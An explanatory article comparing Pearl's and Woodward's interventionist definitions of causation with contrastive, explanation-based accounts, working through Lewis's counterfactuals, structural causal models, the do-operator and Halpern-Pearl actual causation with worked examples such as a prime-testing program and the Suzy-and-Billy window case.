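# What counts as a cause: Pearl's interventionist definition and the contrastive, insight-based alternative

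## What does it mean to say that one thing caused another?

Causation is the relation between a cause and its effect, such as a spark and the fire it starts. Courts rely on judgments about causation to assign liability, doctors to choose treatments, and engineers to trace faults. Most of these judgments come easily, but stating what makes them true is much harder. In his 1996 public lecture *The Art and Science of Cause and Effect*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl observed that everyone understands that the rooster's crow does not cause the sun to rise, but even that fact is hard to write as an equation. An ordinary equation linking the crow and the sunrise can be read in either direction, so it doesn't show which one, if either, causes the other.

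According to the interventionist account, developed by Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, one thing causes another if changing the first by outside intervention would change the second. Pearl gave this account a mathematical form. According to the competing insight-based account, the cause of an outcome is whatever best explains why that outcome occurred rather than a stated alternative. This account is a family of views with no founding text, and the philosophers who contributed its parts do not all accept the whole.

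### General and particular claims

"Smoking causes cancer" is a general claim about a kind of behaviour and a kind of disease, and it can be true even though many smokers never develop cancer. "This spark caused this fire" is a particular claim about two specific events. Philosophers call the cause in a particular claim an actual cause.

A particular causal claim can be true when the matching general claim is false, and a general claim can be true even if nothing it describes has ever happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2022) gives an example of each. A golfer hits a ball into a tree, and the ball rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused this hole-in-one, but hitting trees does not cause holes-in-one. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death, even though nobody has ever drunk one.

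Philosophers disagree about whether general causal claims or claims about particular cases are more basic. Some think the general claim that smoking causes cancer is part of what makes it true that Chris's smoking caused his cancer. Others read general claims as loose generalisations over particular episodes, true in the way that "mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true although most mosquitoes do not. Ellery Eells used the plutonium case against the second view and analysed the two sorts of claim separately.

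Scientists often prefer to say instead that how much water a plant gets affects how tall it grows. The amount of water and the plant's height are variables, quantities that can take different values. Pearl's definition uses variables in a structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on others. Philosophers now use such models for both general and particular claims.

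### From Hume to Lewis

The modern debate begins with the Scottish philosopher David Hume, who argued in 1748 that nobody ever observes a cause making its effect happen. Someone who watches one billiard ball strike another sees the second ball move after the first arrives, but sees no power passing between them. After many such collisions, the observer comes to expect the second ball to move, and only then speaks of cause and effect. Hume defined a cause as an object followed by another, where all objects similar to the first are followed by objects similar to the second, a relation known as constant conjunction. He then added, as if restating the definition, that "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed".

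Hume's added clause is a different definition, because constant conjunction concerns what does happen across many similar cases, while the clause concerns what would have happened in a single case without the cause. *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001) finds it difficult to understand how Hume could have confused the two, and he never developed the second idea. In the same passage, Hume also defines a cause as an object whose appearance always brings the thought of the effect to mind. This makes the definition depend on an observer, which is roughly what critics today accuse the insight-based account of doing.

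For two centuries, most philosophers who followed Hume refined his idea of constant conjunction. John Stuart Mill, for instance, insisted that the relevant regularities be laws of nature. By the 1970s, a typical version defined a cause as any member of a minimal set of actual conditions that, given the laws of nature, together suffice for the effect. The set is minimal if removing any one condition would leave the rest insufficient. For a fire, the set might contain the spark, the oxygen and the dry wood.

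In *Causation* (1973), David Lewis argued that analyses of this type count too many things as causes. Suppose low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings a storm. Given the laws of nature and a working barometer, the falling needle guarantees that the pressure was low and therefore that a storm would come. The needle's fall thus belongs to a set of conditions sufficient for the storm, so it looks like a cause of the storm. By the same reasoning, it looks like a cause of the low pressure that moved the needle. Preemption, in which one event brings about an outcome that a backup would otherwise have brought about, is also a problem, because the idle backup can pass the test too. Lewis could not prove that these analyses were beyond repair, but he thought the prospects poor enough to justify starting again from Hume's discarded clause.

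That clause is a counterfactual, a conditional sentence about what would have been true if something else, usually something false, had been true. Collins, Hall and Paul give the simplest example in *Counterfactuals and Causation*. Someone strikes a glass and it shatters. Saying that the blow caused the shattering means that the glass would not have shattered if nobody had struck it.

Philosophers had long distrusted such sentences because it was unclear what makes them true. We cannot observe the situation in which nobody struck the glass. We also cannot fix one list of background facts and work out what follows, because the right list changes with the sentence. When we say that a match would light if someone struck it, we assume that there is oxygen in the room. We drop that assumption when we say that the match would not light if someone struck it in a room without oxygen.

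Robert Stalnaker and Lewis used possible worlds to explain when counterfactuals are true. Possible worlds are complete ways that things might have been, ranked by how closely they resemble the actual world. On Lewis's rule, "if A were true, C would be true" holds when some world with both A and C is closer to ours than any world with A but without C. If A is impossible, so that no possible world contains it, the rule makes the sentence true whatever C is.

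The analysis then depends on which possible worlds count as close to ours. Lewis worked it out for a deterministic world, where nothing could have happened differently at a given moment unless the past had been different or a law had been broken. He preferred a tiny, local breach of law. In the closest worlds, history matches ours until just before the event in question, a small "miracle" prevents the event, and the laws hold again from then on. This solves the barometer problem. If the needle had not fallen, the pressure would still have been low and the storm would still have come, so the needle did not cause the storm. If the pressure had not dropped, there would have been no storm, so the drop in pressure did cause it.

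The ranking of worlds has remained the weak point. Adam Elga showed in 2000 that Lewis's criteria do not reliably hold the past fixed when the physics of entropy is considered, an objection that Collins and colleagues call serious. Pearl's models are appealing partly because they avoid this problem, since their equations determine what stays the same when something changes.

Lewis defines causation in terms of counterfactuals. When two distinct events have both occurred, the later one *causally depends* on the earlier one if it would not have occurred without the earlier one. An event is a *cause* of another if a chain of such dependences leads from the first to the second. Lewis needed the chain because a cause may have a backup, in which case the effect would have happened anyway. The events must be distinct to rule out cases like saying "hello" loudly. Nobody can do that without saying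 "hello", but saying "hello" does not cause saying it loudly, because the two are not separate events.

### Causing and explaining

Lewis deliberately defined causes broadly. By his definition, the oxygen in the room was as much a cause of the fire as the spark was, because there would have been no fire if either had been missing. He knew that people single out one of these and call it "the" cause, but he declined to explain how they choose it.

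Peter Lipton's *Making a Difference* starts from the same pair. The oxygen and the spark both caused the fire, but normally only the spark explains it. What explains an event can also vary from person to person. In an example Lipton takes from the legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, an Indian peasant explains a famine by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to keep food reserves. Lipton argues that they are asking different questions. The peasant wants to know why there is a famine this year rather than in other years, and the official wants to know why there is a famine in India rather than in other countries.

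The alternative that follows "rather than" is the foil, and the person asking takes it for granted that the foil did not happen. Often the foil could not have happened alongside the actual outcome, as when someone asks why one runner rather than another won a race. But one can also ask why India had a famine and Egypt did not, even though both countries could have had one. People often leave the foil unstated, and the listener has to guess it from the conversation.

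On Lipton's account, the drought and the missing reserves both caused the famine, and only the choice of explanation changes with the question, so none of this yet shows that *causes* vary too. The older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* (2003) describes a similar distinction that Donald Davidson drew between causation and explanation. John, who is tense, says "hello" too loudly. For Davidson, the tension caused John's greeting however one describes it, but *explains* the greeting only when one describes it as loud. On this view, causation holds between events themselves, while explanation depends on how people describe them.

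Other philosophers reject this way of separating causation from explanation. In a case suggested by Fred Dretske's work, a shop has perfect security, so Susan will be arrested if she steals anything, and she steals a bicycle. Her stealing the bicycle caused her arrest if the contrast is with buying it, but seemingly not if the contrast is with stealing a canoe, because she would have been arrested for that too. The answer changes with the contrast even though there was only one theft. A follower of Davidson can reply that only the explanation has changed. Jonathan Schaffer replies that causation itself relates four things, a cause and its alternative and an effect and its alternative. Michael Strevens holds that ordinary statements of the form "c was a cause of e" assert that c is part of the causal explanation of e.

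The insight-based account draws on all of these. It takes the foil from Bas van Fraassen and Schaffer, and it follows Strevens in holding that a causal statement reports an explanation. It then treats the factor that explains best as the cause, a step that Lipton's argument does not require. Everyday speech makes this step feel natural, since causal claims often answer a "why" question, spoken or unspoken, as the psychologists Lombrozo and Vasilyeva observe in *Causal Explanation*. But this does not make causing and explaining the same thing, and much of the dispute is about whether there is a good reason to merge them.

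The interventionist and contrastive accounts overlap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation* treats Woodward's interventionism and Schaffer's contrastive theory as branches of the counterfactual approach. Interventionists also have a theory of explanation, and Woodward accepts that explanations can involve contrasts. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) describes and challenges his further view that, once someone has fixed the "why" question, the quality of an answer does not depend on who is listening.

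### A program and three of its runs

A short computer program makes a good test case because we can inspect every step. This one tests whether a whole number n, at least 2, is prime, meaning that only 1 and n divide it exactly.

```
for d from 2 up to the square root of n:
    if d divides n:
        print "composite" and stop
print "prime"
```

The search can end at the square root because divisors come in pairs. If n equals a times b, then a and b cannot both be larger than the square root of n, so if n has no divisor from 2 up to its square root, its only larger divisor is n itself. The program is deterministic, so the same n always produces the same steps and the same printed word unless someone changes the code or interferes with the machine.

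When the program receives 91, whose square root is about 9.5, it tries 2 through 6, none of which divides 91. It then tries 7, which does (7 × 13 = 91), so it prints "composite" and stops without trying 8 or 9.

The run for 12 is shorter. The square root of 12 is about 3.5, so the only candidates are 2 and 3. The program tries 2, finds that it divides 12, prints "composite" and stops. It never reaches 3, which also divides 12 and would have led to the same output.

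The third number is 641, whose square root is about 25.3. The program tries all 24 values of d from 2 to 25. None of them divides 641, so the loop ends and the program prints "prime".

The two definitions can disagree about these runs because changing a step can change the printed word even when that step isn't the best explanation of why the program printed that word rather than the other one.

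## How does Pearl define a cause?

Pearl applies the interventionist test inside a model of how some part of the world works. The answer depends on how good the model is, and several objections to the definition are about where the model gets its causal content.

### Structural causal models

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines a structural causal model as having four parts. The background (exogenous) variables get their values from outside the model, while the model explains the values of the internal (endogenous) variables. Each internal variable has one equation, which gives its value as a function of other variables. The fourth part is a probability distribution over the background variables, since the modeller usually does not know their values.

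A context is a complete set of values for the background variables. Bareinboim and colleagues rule out circular dependence among the equations, so given a context, the equations can be solved one after another to get exactly one value for each variable. All randomness comes from the context.

The equations also have a direction, unlike an ordinary equation linking the rooster's crow and the sunrise. *Causal inference in statistics* (Pearl, 2009) gives the example of a disease and its symptom, y = βx + u, where x is the severity of the disease, y is the severity of the symptom, β is a fixed number, and u covers everything else that affects the symptom. The variable on the left takes its value from those on the right, so the equation cannot be rearranged to make the symptom a cause of the disease.

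Pearl also assumes that the equations are autonomous, meaning that changing the process behind one leaves the others unchanged. For example, a mechanic can disconnect a speedometer without altering how the engine turns the wheels. Autonomy lets the model represent an intervention. To carry out do(X = x), Pearl replaces the equation for X with X = x and keeps the other equations and the distribution over contexts.

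Two models can fit the same observations but predict different effects of an intervention. Woodward's *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows this with a pair of linear models. With numbers filled in, the first might be Y = 2X + U and Z = X + 3Y + V. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V. The second model keeps the equation for Y but uses this new one for Z. Both models give the same values of X, Y and Z in every context, so measuring these variables cannot distinguish the models. But forcing Y up by one raises Z by three in the first model and does not change Z in the second, where Y no longer appears in the equation for Z. Pearl concludes that every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observation alone cannot test.

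Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, compare structural models with two other major frameworks, potential outcomes and causal graphs. The potential outcomes framework starts from the result each individual would have under each treatment, while causal graphs draw arrows from causes to effects. Pearl regards both as restricted versions of structural models.

### Seeing and doing

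Pearl writes P(Y | do(X = x)) for the probability of Y in the model after an intervention sets X to x. X causes Y if P(Y | do(X = x)) differs from P(Y | do(X = x′)) for some pair of values x and x′. The ordinary conditional probability P(Y | X = x) is instead the probability of Y among the cases where X happens to equal x without intervention.

The barometer from the last section shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that the model has these three equations:

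```
pressure  = low with probability 0.3, otherwise high
barometer = pressure
storm     = yes with probability 0.8 if pressure is low,
            yes with probability 0.1 if pressure is high
```

(Strictly, the chance in the third line belongs in a background variable. Nature draws a number between 0 and 1, say, and a storm comes if the number falls below 0.8 when pressure is low, or below 0.1 when it is high.)

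Someone who *sees* a low reading learns that the pressure is low, so the probability of a storm is 0.8. After a high reading, it is 0.1. Now suppose someone *forces* the needle to "low" with a finger. In the model, the constant "low" replaces the second equation. The pressure is still low with probability 0.3, and the storm still depends only on the pressure, so its probability is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Forcing the needle to "high" gives the same probability.

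| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a storm after seeing the reading | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Probability of a storm after forcing the reading | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Probability of a storm after forcing the pressure | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The two numbers in the middle row are equal, so the barometer reading does not cause storms. The two numbers in the last row differ, so the pressure does cause them.

Seeing and doing can even lead to opposite conclusions. In a medical example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient and kills everyone else. Doctors give it mainly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have in this example. Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who do not. The drug looks good because most of the patients who take it are resistant.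 If a health official made everyone take it, only 25% would survive, against 40% if nobody took it.

The general definition can miss causes because it compares probabilities across a whole population. Suppose a treatment saves half of all patients, who would otherwise die, and kills the other half, who would otherwise live. The survival rate is 50% with or without the treatment, so by the definition treatment does not cause survival, even though it determines whether each patient lives. Pearl notes that no ordinary experiment could uncover this, since nobody can test the same patient both with and without the treatment.

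Effects can also cancel within a single case. Let Z = 2X and Y = 3Z − 6X. Raising X by one adds six to Y through Z and subtracts six directly, so no intervention on X alone changes Y. Woodward therefore calls X a total cause of Y if some intervention on X changes Y, and a direct cause if changing X changes Y while separate interventions hold every other variable in the model fixed. Here, with Z fixed, Y falls by six for each unit added to X, so X is a direct cause of Y but not a total cause.

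### A single case in three steps

For Pearl, general causal claims and claims about particular events differ only in how much we know about the situation. "Drinking hemlock causes death" leaves most of the context open and averages over it, while "Socrates' drinking hemlock caused his death" concerns one context. If we know that context, we can replace the equation for X and solve the remaining equations for the value Y would have had.

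We usually do not know the context, so the calculation takes three steps. First, we use what actually happened to infer the context, or at least to narrow it down. Second, we intervene by replacing the equation for the supposed cause. Third, we solve the altered model in the inferred context to predict the outcome. In the drug example, if a patient went without the drug and died, the chance that the patient was resistant is only about 2%. The drug saves only resistant patients, so the chance that it would have saved this patient is also about 2%, although it would save 25% of patients picked at random.

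The same three steps apply to the prime-testing program when its input n is 91. For each candidate d from 2 to 9, let the variable T(d) be "yes" if the program reaches d and finds that d divides n, and "no" otherwise. The output is "composite" if any T(d) is "yes" and "prime" if none is. The context is n, because it comes from outside.

Anyone who typed in the number knows that n = 91. Someone who saw only that the program stopped at 7 and printed "composite" couldn't tell 91 from 77, 119 or 539, for example.

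To intervene, we force the test at d = 7 to fail, so that T(7) is "no" for every n. A programmer could do this with one extra line of code. Everything else stays the same, including the rule that the search continues until a test succeeds or the candidates run out.

Now we run the altered program on 91. The tests from 2 to 6 fail as before, and we force the test at 7 to fail. The program then tries 8 and 9, which leave remainders of 3 and 1, so the loop ends and it prints "prime". This answer is wrong because the intervention changed the outcome of a test and not the arithmetic. But the output changed, so the success of the test at 7 was a but-for cause of "composite", an event without which the outcome would not have occurred. With 539, which is 7 × 7 × 11, the altered program would have continued to 11 and printed "composite" anyway, so the first step cannot be skipped.

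By contrast, the results of the tests at 5 and 8 made no difference to what the program printed. If we force the test at 5 to succeed, the program stops earlier but still prints "composite". If we force the test at 8 to succeed, nothing changes, because the program never reaches that test.

*Unintended Consequences* (2026) allows agents to intervene only on internal variables, and the input n is a background variable in this model. A modeller who wants to count n as a cause can make it internal by giving it an equation of its own. Replacing 91 with the prime number 97 then changes the output, so n is a cause too. The list of causes therefore depends partly on the choice of variables, which raises the question of whether causes depend on the person who chooses them. The run for 12 raises another difficulty, because 3 would produce the same output if 2 did not. Joseph Halpern and Pearl devised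 a more elaborate definition for such cases.

In Pearl's models, replacing an equation serves the same purpose as Lewis's small miracle. This replacement also works for deterministic programs, where the change comes from outside the model.

The interventionist method and Lewis's ranking of worlds sometimes disagree. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, Woodward describes an event C that causes E both directly and through many intermediate events, and asks whether E would have occurred if none of the intermediate events had. On the interventionist reading it would, because C still occurs and produces E directly. On Lewis's ranking, keeping C while removing the intermediate events takes a separate miracle for each, whereas removing C takes only one. The closest world therefore lacks C, and E does not occur in it. Woodward's answer seems better,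 since the question concerned only the intermediate events.

### Woodward's conditions

Pearl's do(X = x) involves no account of what brings the change about. Woodward wants one, because real manipulations often go wrong. He treats an intervention as a variable in its own right, I, and always defines it with respect to a pair of variables, X and its possible effect Y. It must meet four conditions:

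1. I is the only thing that sets the value of X, so X no longer depends on its usual causes.
2. I does not affect Y by any route that bypasses X.
3. Nothing that affects Y by a route bypassing X also causes I.
4. I leaves all other causes of Y unchanged, except those that lie on the path from X to Y.

X then causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y.

Each condition excludes a kind of misleading experiment. An experimenter who nudges the barometer needle while leaving it partly connected to the pressure violates the first condition. A doctor whose patients recover because swallowing any pill cheers them up violates the second, since giving the pill helps them by a route that does not involve the drug. The third excludes an experimenter who checks the pressure and then sets the needle to match. The needle would still vary with the storms, and we would wrongly conclude that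 it caused them. This last case is also a counterexample to Peter Menzies and Huw Price's older theory that a cause is an effective means by which a free agent could bring about the effect, because the experimenter's choice may be free and still follow the pressure. A process that involves no human being can also count as an intervention if it meets the four conditions.

Woodward's account differs from Pearl's in three ways. First, Pearl requires an intervention on X to leave every other mechanism intact, which seems to include the mechanism linking X to Y, while Woodward's conditions do not mention that link. Second, Woodward measures an effect by comparing two settings of X in the same circumstances, whereas Pearl's P(Y | do(X = x)) describes the distribution of Y under one setting, which also reflects Y's other causes. Third, Woodward treats whether an intervention is possible as a serious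 question, while Pearl simply sets the variable.

### The charge of circularity

To intervene on X is to cause X to change, so defining causation in terms of interventions seems circular. Woodward admits that critics have, if anything, understated the problem. An intervention must cause X and lack various other causal connections, so all four conditions for an intervention use causal language.

He replies that the circularity is harmless, because finding out whether X causes Y never requires already knowing the answer. We need to know other things, such as whether the experimenter's coin toss affects recovery except through the drug. Scientists learn new causal facts from experiments, which would be hard to explain if they had to know the answer before they began.

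The theory also disagrees with its rivals about what counts as a cause, which a merely circular definition could not do. For example, a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies. Watering it would have kept it alive, so on the interventionist account the failure to water caused the death. Theories that require a physical process to carry energy or momentum from cause to effect do not allow an absence to be a cause.

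Strandin (2020) argues in *Taking Control* that the circle is vicious if we take Woodward's theory as a definition of causation. The reply about experiments shows how someone who already knows some causal facts can learn more, but not what makes the first of those facts true. The claim that the coin toss affects recovery only through the drug is itself causal. By the definition, it is true because of what further interventions would do, and those interventions must meet causal conditions of their own. Strandin still accepts part of the theory as an account of what interventions are and why manipulating things teaches us so much about causes.

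This objection matters only if the theory was supposed to explain causation in terms of something else, and neither Pearl nor Woodward claims that it does. Pearl begins with equations that already have a direction and uses them to work out what follows from a change. Someone who has a model can therefore use the definition to work out exactly what each causal claim in it means, but cannot use it to explain causation to a person with no causal knowledge.

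### Causes that nobody can manipulate

The moon's gravity causes the tides, but nobody can alter it. There may be no physically possible way to do so that meets Woodward's conditions, because anything massive enough to move the moon would probably also pull on the oceans, which breaks the second condition. Woodward answers that we can use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if the moon's pull changed and nothing else did. For him, the intervention need not be physically possible, as long as a well-grounded theory gives a clear answer about its effect.

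Pearl can handle this case more easily because he can set the moon's pull to any value in the model. But Woodward credits Christopher Hitchcock with showing that plugging in values does not reveal which way causation runs. We can also put different tides into the equation that links them to the moon's pull and calculate a different pull, yet the tides do not cause the moon's gravity. Pearl can answer that his equations, unlike those of algebra, have a direction, but then the modeller had to know that direction in advance.

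Some critics go further and argue that the idea of manipulating certain causes makes no sense. We have no idea what turning a raven into a lizard would involve, so it is unclear what would follow if someone did it. The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin concluded that nothing of this kind can be a cause, and people who followed them applied this conclusion to race and sex. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman similarly argued that "the effect of obesity" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the weight is to change, because diet and exercise can bring a person to the same weight with different effects on the risk of death.

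Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, answers that they have confused the effect of a state with the effects of the methods for producing it. Exercise may well affect the heart in ways other than by reducing fat, but those are effects of exercise, not of obesity. The expression do(obesity = x) stands for an ideal change in obesity alone, with every process that responds to obesity left intact. Engineers likewise talk about the effect of tyre pressure on how bumpy a ride is, although nobody can change the pressure without changing the temperature, the volume or the amount of air. On Pearl's view, manipulation is only a convenient way of investigating nature, and something is a cause because other things respond to it.

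Knowing the effect of an action can be useful even if nobody can take that action. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, gives the example of diets that might lengthen life by lowering cholesterol. Suppose a diet changes cholesterol by a units, and each unit of cholesterol changes life expectancy by b years. If the diet works only through cholesterol, it changes life expectancy by a × b years. Nobody can adjust cholesterol directly, so b is the effect of an impossible action. But if studies show that b is zero, no diet that works only through cholesterol can lengthen life, including diets that nobody has invented yet. Researchers can also test b indirectly, by checking the model's other predictions against experiments on things they can control.

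This reply works well for cholesterol, which is one definite quantity, but less well for obesity. Pearl concedes that body-mass index is a coarse measure of obesity, which should ideally be represented as a list of many factors. If two bodies with the same index carry fat in different places, do(obesity = x) has no single result until the modeller says which list of factors x refers to. Hernán and Taubman were right that something needs specifying, but the modeller needs to specify the state of the body rather than the method of reaching it.

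Pearl writes that if the model includes the whole universe, "causality disappears because interventions disappear", since nothing remains outside the model to intervene.

### Norton's reduced interventionism

In *The Metaphysics of Causation: An Empiricist Critique*, the philosopher John Norton (2022) cuts the theory down so that neither objection applies. At least in some cases, he takes the idea of an intervention from our ordinary understanding of human action and does not analyse it further. When someone throws a switch and a lamp lights up, throwing the switch is the intervention, and the causal process is the spread of that change through the circuit to the lamp. The definition is no longer circular, because the first step is not itself a causal claim. The change that one intervention produces can then serve as an intervention on the next thing in the chain, which extends the theory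 beyond direct human action.

Norton sees no reason to call something a cause if nobody can manipulate it. He accepts all the physics of how electric currents in the Earth's molten interior produce its magnetic field, but he denies that the word "cause" adds any fact to that physics. He suggests that causal labels may be like a florist's division of plants into flowers and weeds, which is useful in the shop but has no basis in botany. The label "cause" is useful because it marks the processes that we can turn to our advantage.

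Geologists say that moving plates cause earthquakes, and they mean it in the same sense as when they say that a hammer blow cracked a rock. On Norton's version, the first claim is at best a loose way of speaking. What counts as a cause would also change with technology, since people could not manipulate rain, to use Pearl's example, until they learned to seed clouds. Norton accepts this and calls his account "essentially and irremediably anthropocentric". Causes would then depend on what people can do, but not on what any one person is asking.

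## Which event was the cause when a backup would have done the same?

The but-for test gave the right answer for the prime-testing program's run with 91, but it gives the wrong one for 12, where the program stops at 2. If we force the divisibility check at 2 to fail, the program moves on to 3, which also divides 12, and still prints "composite".

By the but-for test, the success at 2 did not cause the output. The test at 3 did not cause it either, because the program never ran that test. Yet the program printed "composite" when it did because the test at 2 succeeded. The general claim that the test at 2 affects the output is still true, because for n = 4, where 2 is the only candidate, forcing that test to fail makes the program print "prime". The but-for test gives the wrong answer only for particular runs in which a backup would have produced the same output.

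Cases in which a backup would have produced the same effect are called preemption. According to *Pearl on Actual Causation* (Hitchcock, 2021), lawyers and philosophers have known since at least 1925 that the but-for test fails in such cases. Lewis tried to repair the test, and Halpern and Pearl later tried in a different way.

### Lewis's chain

Lewis accepted a chain of dependences in place of direct dependence, and the run with 12 contains such a chain. After the test at 2 succeeds, the program issues a print command. If the test had failed, the program would not have issued that command, but a later one after testing 3. If the program had not issued the command, the word "composite" would not have appeared, because the test at 2 would still have succeeded and the program would still have stopped before reaching 3.

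This works only because the program cut off the backup early. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a window, accurately and hard enough to break it. Suzy's stone arrives first and smashes the glass, and Billy's flies through the empty frame a moment later. Nearly everyone judges that Suzy's throw broke the window and Billy's did not. But if Suzy's stone had vanished a centimetre from the glass, Billy's would have broken the window, so the breaking does not depend on any link in the chain from Suzy's throw. Philosophers call this late preemption, and adding more intermediate events to the chain does not help.

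Lewis's chains also lead to causal claims that few people would accept. Suzy throws a stone at the window, and Billy leaps up and blocks it. Billy would not have blocked the stone if Suzy had not thrown it, and the window would have broken if Billy had not blocked the stone. So on Lewis's definition, Suzy's throw caused the window to stay intact.

### Halpern and Pearl's three conditions

Halpern and Pearl keep the but-for test but apply it while holding some other variables fixed. In a given model and context, an event, or a combination of events, is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

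1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. With some set of other variables held at suitable values, the outcome would not have happened if the event had not.
3. If the event is a combination, no smaller part of it meets the first two conditions.

The third condition excludes irrelevant additions from a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

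Most of the difficulty is in deciding which values are "suitable". Halpern (2015) compares three answers in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*.

The original version, from 2001, lets us set variables to values they never had. We show that Suzy's throw broke the window by supposing that Billy did not throw, because whether the window breaks then depends on Suzy. But we could equally suppose that Suzy did not throw, which would make Billy's throw a cause. To prevent this, the definition also requires that, with the supposed cause in place, the outcome still happens in the imagined situation even if we return any of the variables on the causal process to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this requirement because, if Suzy does not throw and Billy does, but we return "Billy's stone hits the window" to its actual value, "no", the window does not break.

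The updated 2005 version responds to a counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl. Ann loads Bob's gun, but Bob never fires it. Carl shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. If Bob had fired and Carl had not, the prisoner's death would have depended on Ann's loading, so under the original version her loading caused the death. The updated version requires the outcome to still occur even if we make only some of the imagined changes. If Carl does not fire and Bob still doesn't either, the prisoner lives, so Ann's loading is not a cause.

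Halpern's modified version is simpler. It lets us hold other variables only at their actual values, so we cannot suppose that Bob fired. It doesn't need the extra requirement, because if the event occurs and everything else keeps its actual value, the outcome happens as it did. Every but-for cause is a cause on all three versions.

For the run with 12, the modified version needs three equations. As before, T(d) is "yes" if the program reaches d and finds that it divides n:

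```
T(2)   = yes
T(3)   = yes if T(2) is no, otherwise no
output = "composite" if T(2) or T(3) is yes, otherwise "prime"
```

The test at 2 succeeded and the program printed "composite", so the first condition holds. For the second, we freeze the test at 3 at its actual value. The program never reached that test, so T(3) was "no", and we replace its equation with T(3) = no. Then we force T(2) to be "no" as well. Neither test is now positive, so the program prints "prime" and the second condition holds. The third holds because the supposed cause is a single event. The success of the test at 2 was therefore an actual cause of "composite".

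| | T(2) | T(3) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual run | yes | no (never reached) | composite |
| Test at 2 forced to fail | no | yes | composite |
| Test at 2 forced to fail, T(3) frozen | no | no | prime |

The last row is peculiar because 3 does divide 12, so the program can print "prime" only if someone has disabled both tests. But no test at 3 succeeded in the actual run, and the modified version lets us hold any fact about the actual run fixed.

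The calculation for Suzy and Billy follows the same steps, with separate variables for throwing and hitting:

```
Suzy's stone hits  = Suzy throws
Billy's stone hits = Billy throws and Suzy's stone does not hit
window breaks      = Suzy's stone hits or Billy's stone hits
```

Billy's stone did not hit the window, so we hold "Billy's stone hits" at "no" and suppose that Suzy does not throw. Neither stone hits and the window does not break, so Suzy's throw was a cause. If we suppose instead that Billy does not throw, Suzy's stone still hits, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so Billy's throw was not a cause.

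Freezing a variable isolates one route from a cause to its effect. Suzy's throw affects the window by two routes, since it sends her stone towards the glass and stops Billy's stone from hitting. Freezing "Billy's stone hits" closes the second route and leaves the first open. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, give a practical case in which an applicant's gender affects a loan decision both through salary and through the lender's prejudice about who repays. To find the effect through salary alone, we freeze the lender's opinion of the applicant and vary gender. Halpern and Pass's general formula is that A caused B if there is some fact C such that B would not have happened had A not happened and C still been true. The formula uses no equations, so it also works with Lewis's possible worlds.

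### Where the versions disagree

The versions disagree about overdetermination, in which two events each suffice for an outcome and neither cuts off the other. Suppose that lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned it down. On the original and updated versions, the lightning and the match are each a cause, because we may suppose that the other did not happen. On the modified version, neither is a cause alone, because we may hold the match fixed only as it actually was, and a dropped match burns the forest with or without lightning. The cause is the lightning and the match together, and Halpern calls each of them "part of a cause". He admits that calling each one a cause is arguably an advantage of the older versions. However, the modified version can distinguish this fire from one that needed both events, in which each would be a cause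 by itself.

The philosophers Ian Rosenberg and Clark Glymour give a harder case in their review of Halpern's 2016 book, *Actual Causality*. A gang leader shoots a man, and an obedient henchman, who shoots exactly when the leader does, fires at the same moment. Either bullet would have killed him. The leader's shot is a but-for cause, because if he had not fired, the henchman would not have fired either, and the man would have lived. If only the henchman had not fired, the leader's bullet would still have killed the man, and the modified version does not allow us to suppose that the leader held fire. The two shots together do not count as a cause either, because the leader's shot is already a cause by itself. So on the modified version the henchman's shot is neither a cause nor part of one, a result that Rosenberg and Glymour call morally intolerable. On the original and updated versions,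 his shot is a cause, because we may suppose that the leader did not shoot.

The same equations could describe a machine in which one part jams and makes a second part jam, and either jam would spoil the output. Here the reviewers think the modified version is right, because an engineer would want to replace the part that jammed first. Since the equations are the same, a definition that uses only them must either count the second jam as a cause or deny that the henchman caused the death. One could also say the henchman is guilty for some reason other than causing the death, but the reviewers would accept that only with a general principle that separates guilt from causation.

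### What the repair costs

The but-for test needs only a variable for the cause and one for the effect. Halpern and Pearl's definition also involves holding other variables fixed, so its results depend on which other variables are in the model.

Suppose we model the run with 12 using only T(2) and the output. The model correctly predicts that the program would print "composite" even if the test at 2 failed. But there is no T(3) to freeze, so the success at 2 is not a cause in this model. If a model of the window contains only the two throws and the breaking, Suzy and Billy play identical parts, and no definition can separate them. Hitchcock requires a model to give the variables their actual values and imply no false counterfactuals. All of these models meet that standard, so we cannot use it to choose between them.

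Adding variables can also change which event counts as a cause. In the forest fire, we can add a variable for "the match starts the fire without any lightning", whose actual value is "no". The forest now burns if lightning strikes or if this variable is "yes", which happens in exactly the same circumstances as before. But if we hold the variable at "no" and remove the lightning, there is no fire, so the lightning is now a cause by itself and the match is not even part of one. A variable for "the lightning starts the fire without any match" would have reversed the result. The same method can make the henchman's shot a cause, because if we add a variable for "the leader's bullet kills without the henchman's", hold it at "no" and suppose that the henchman does not fire, the man survives.

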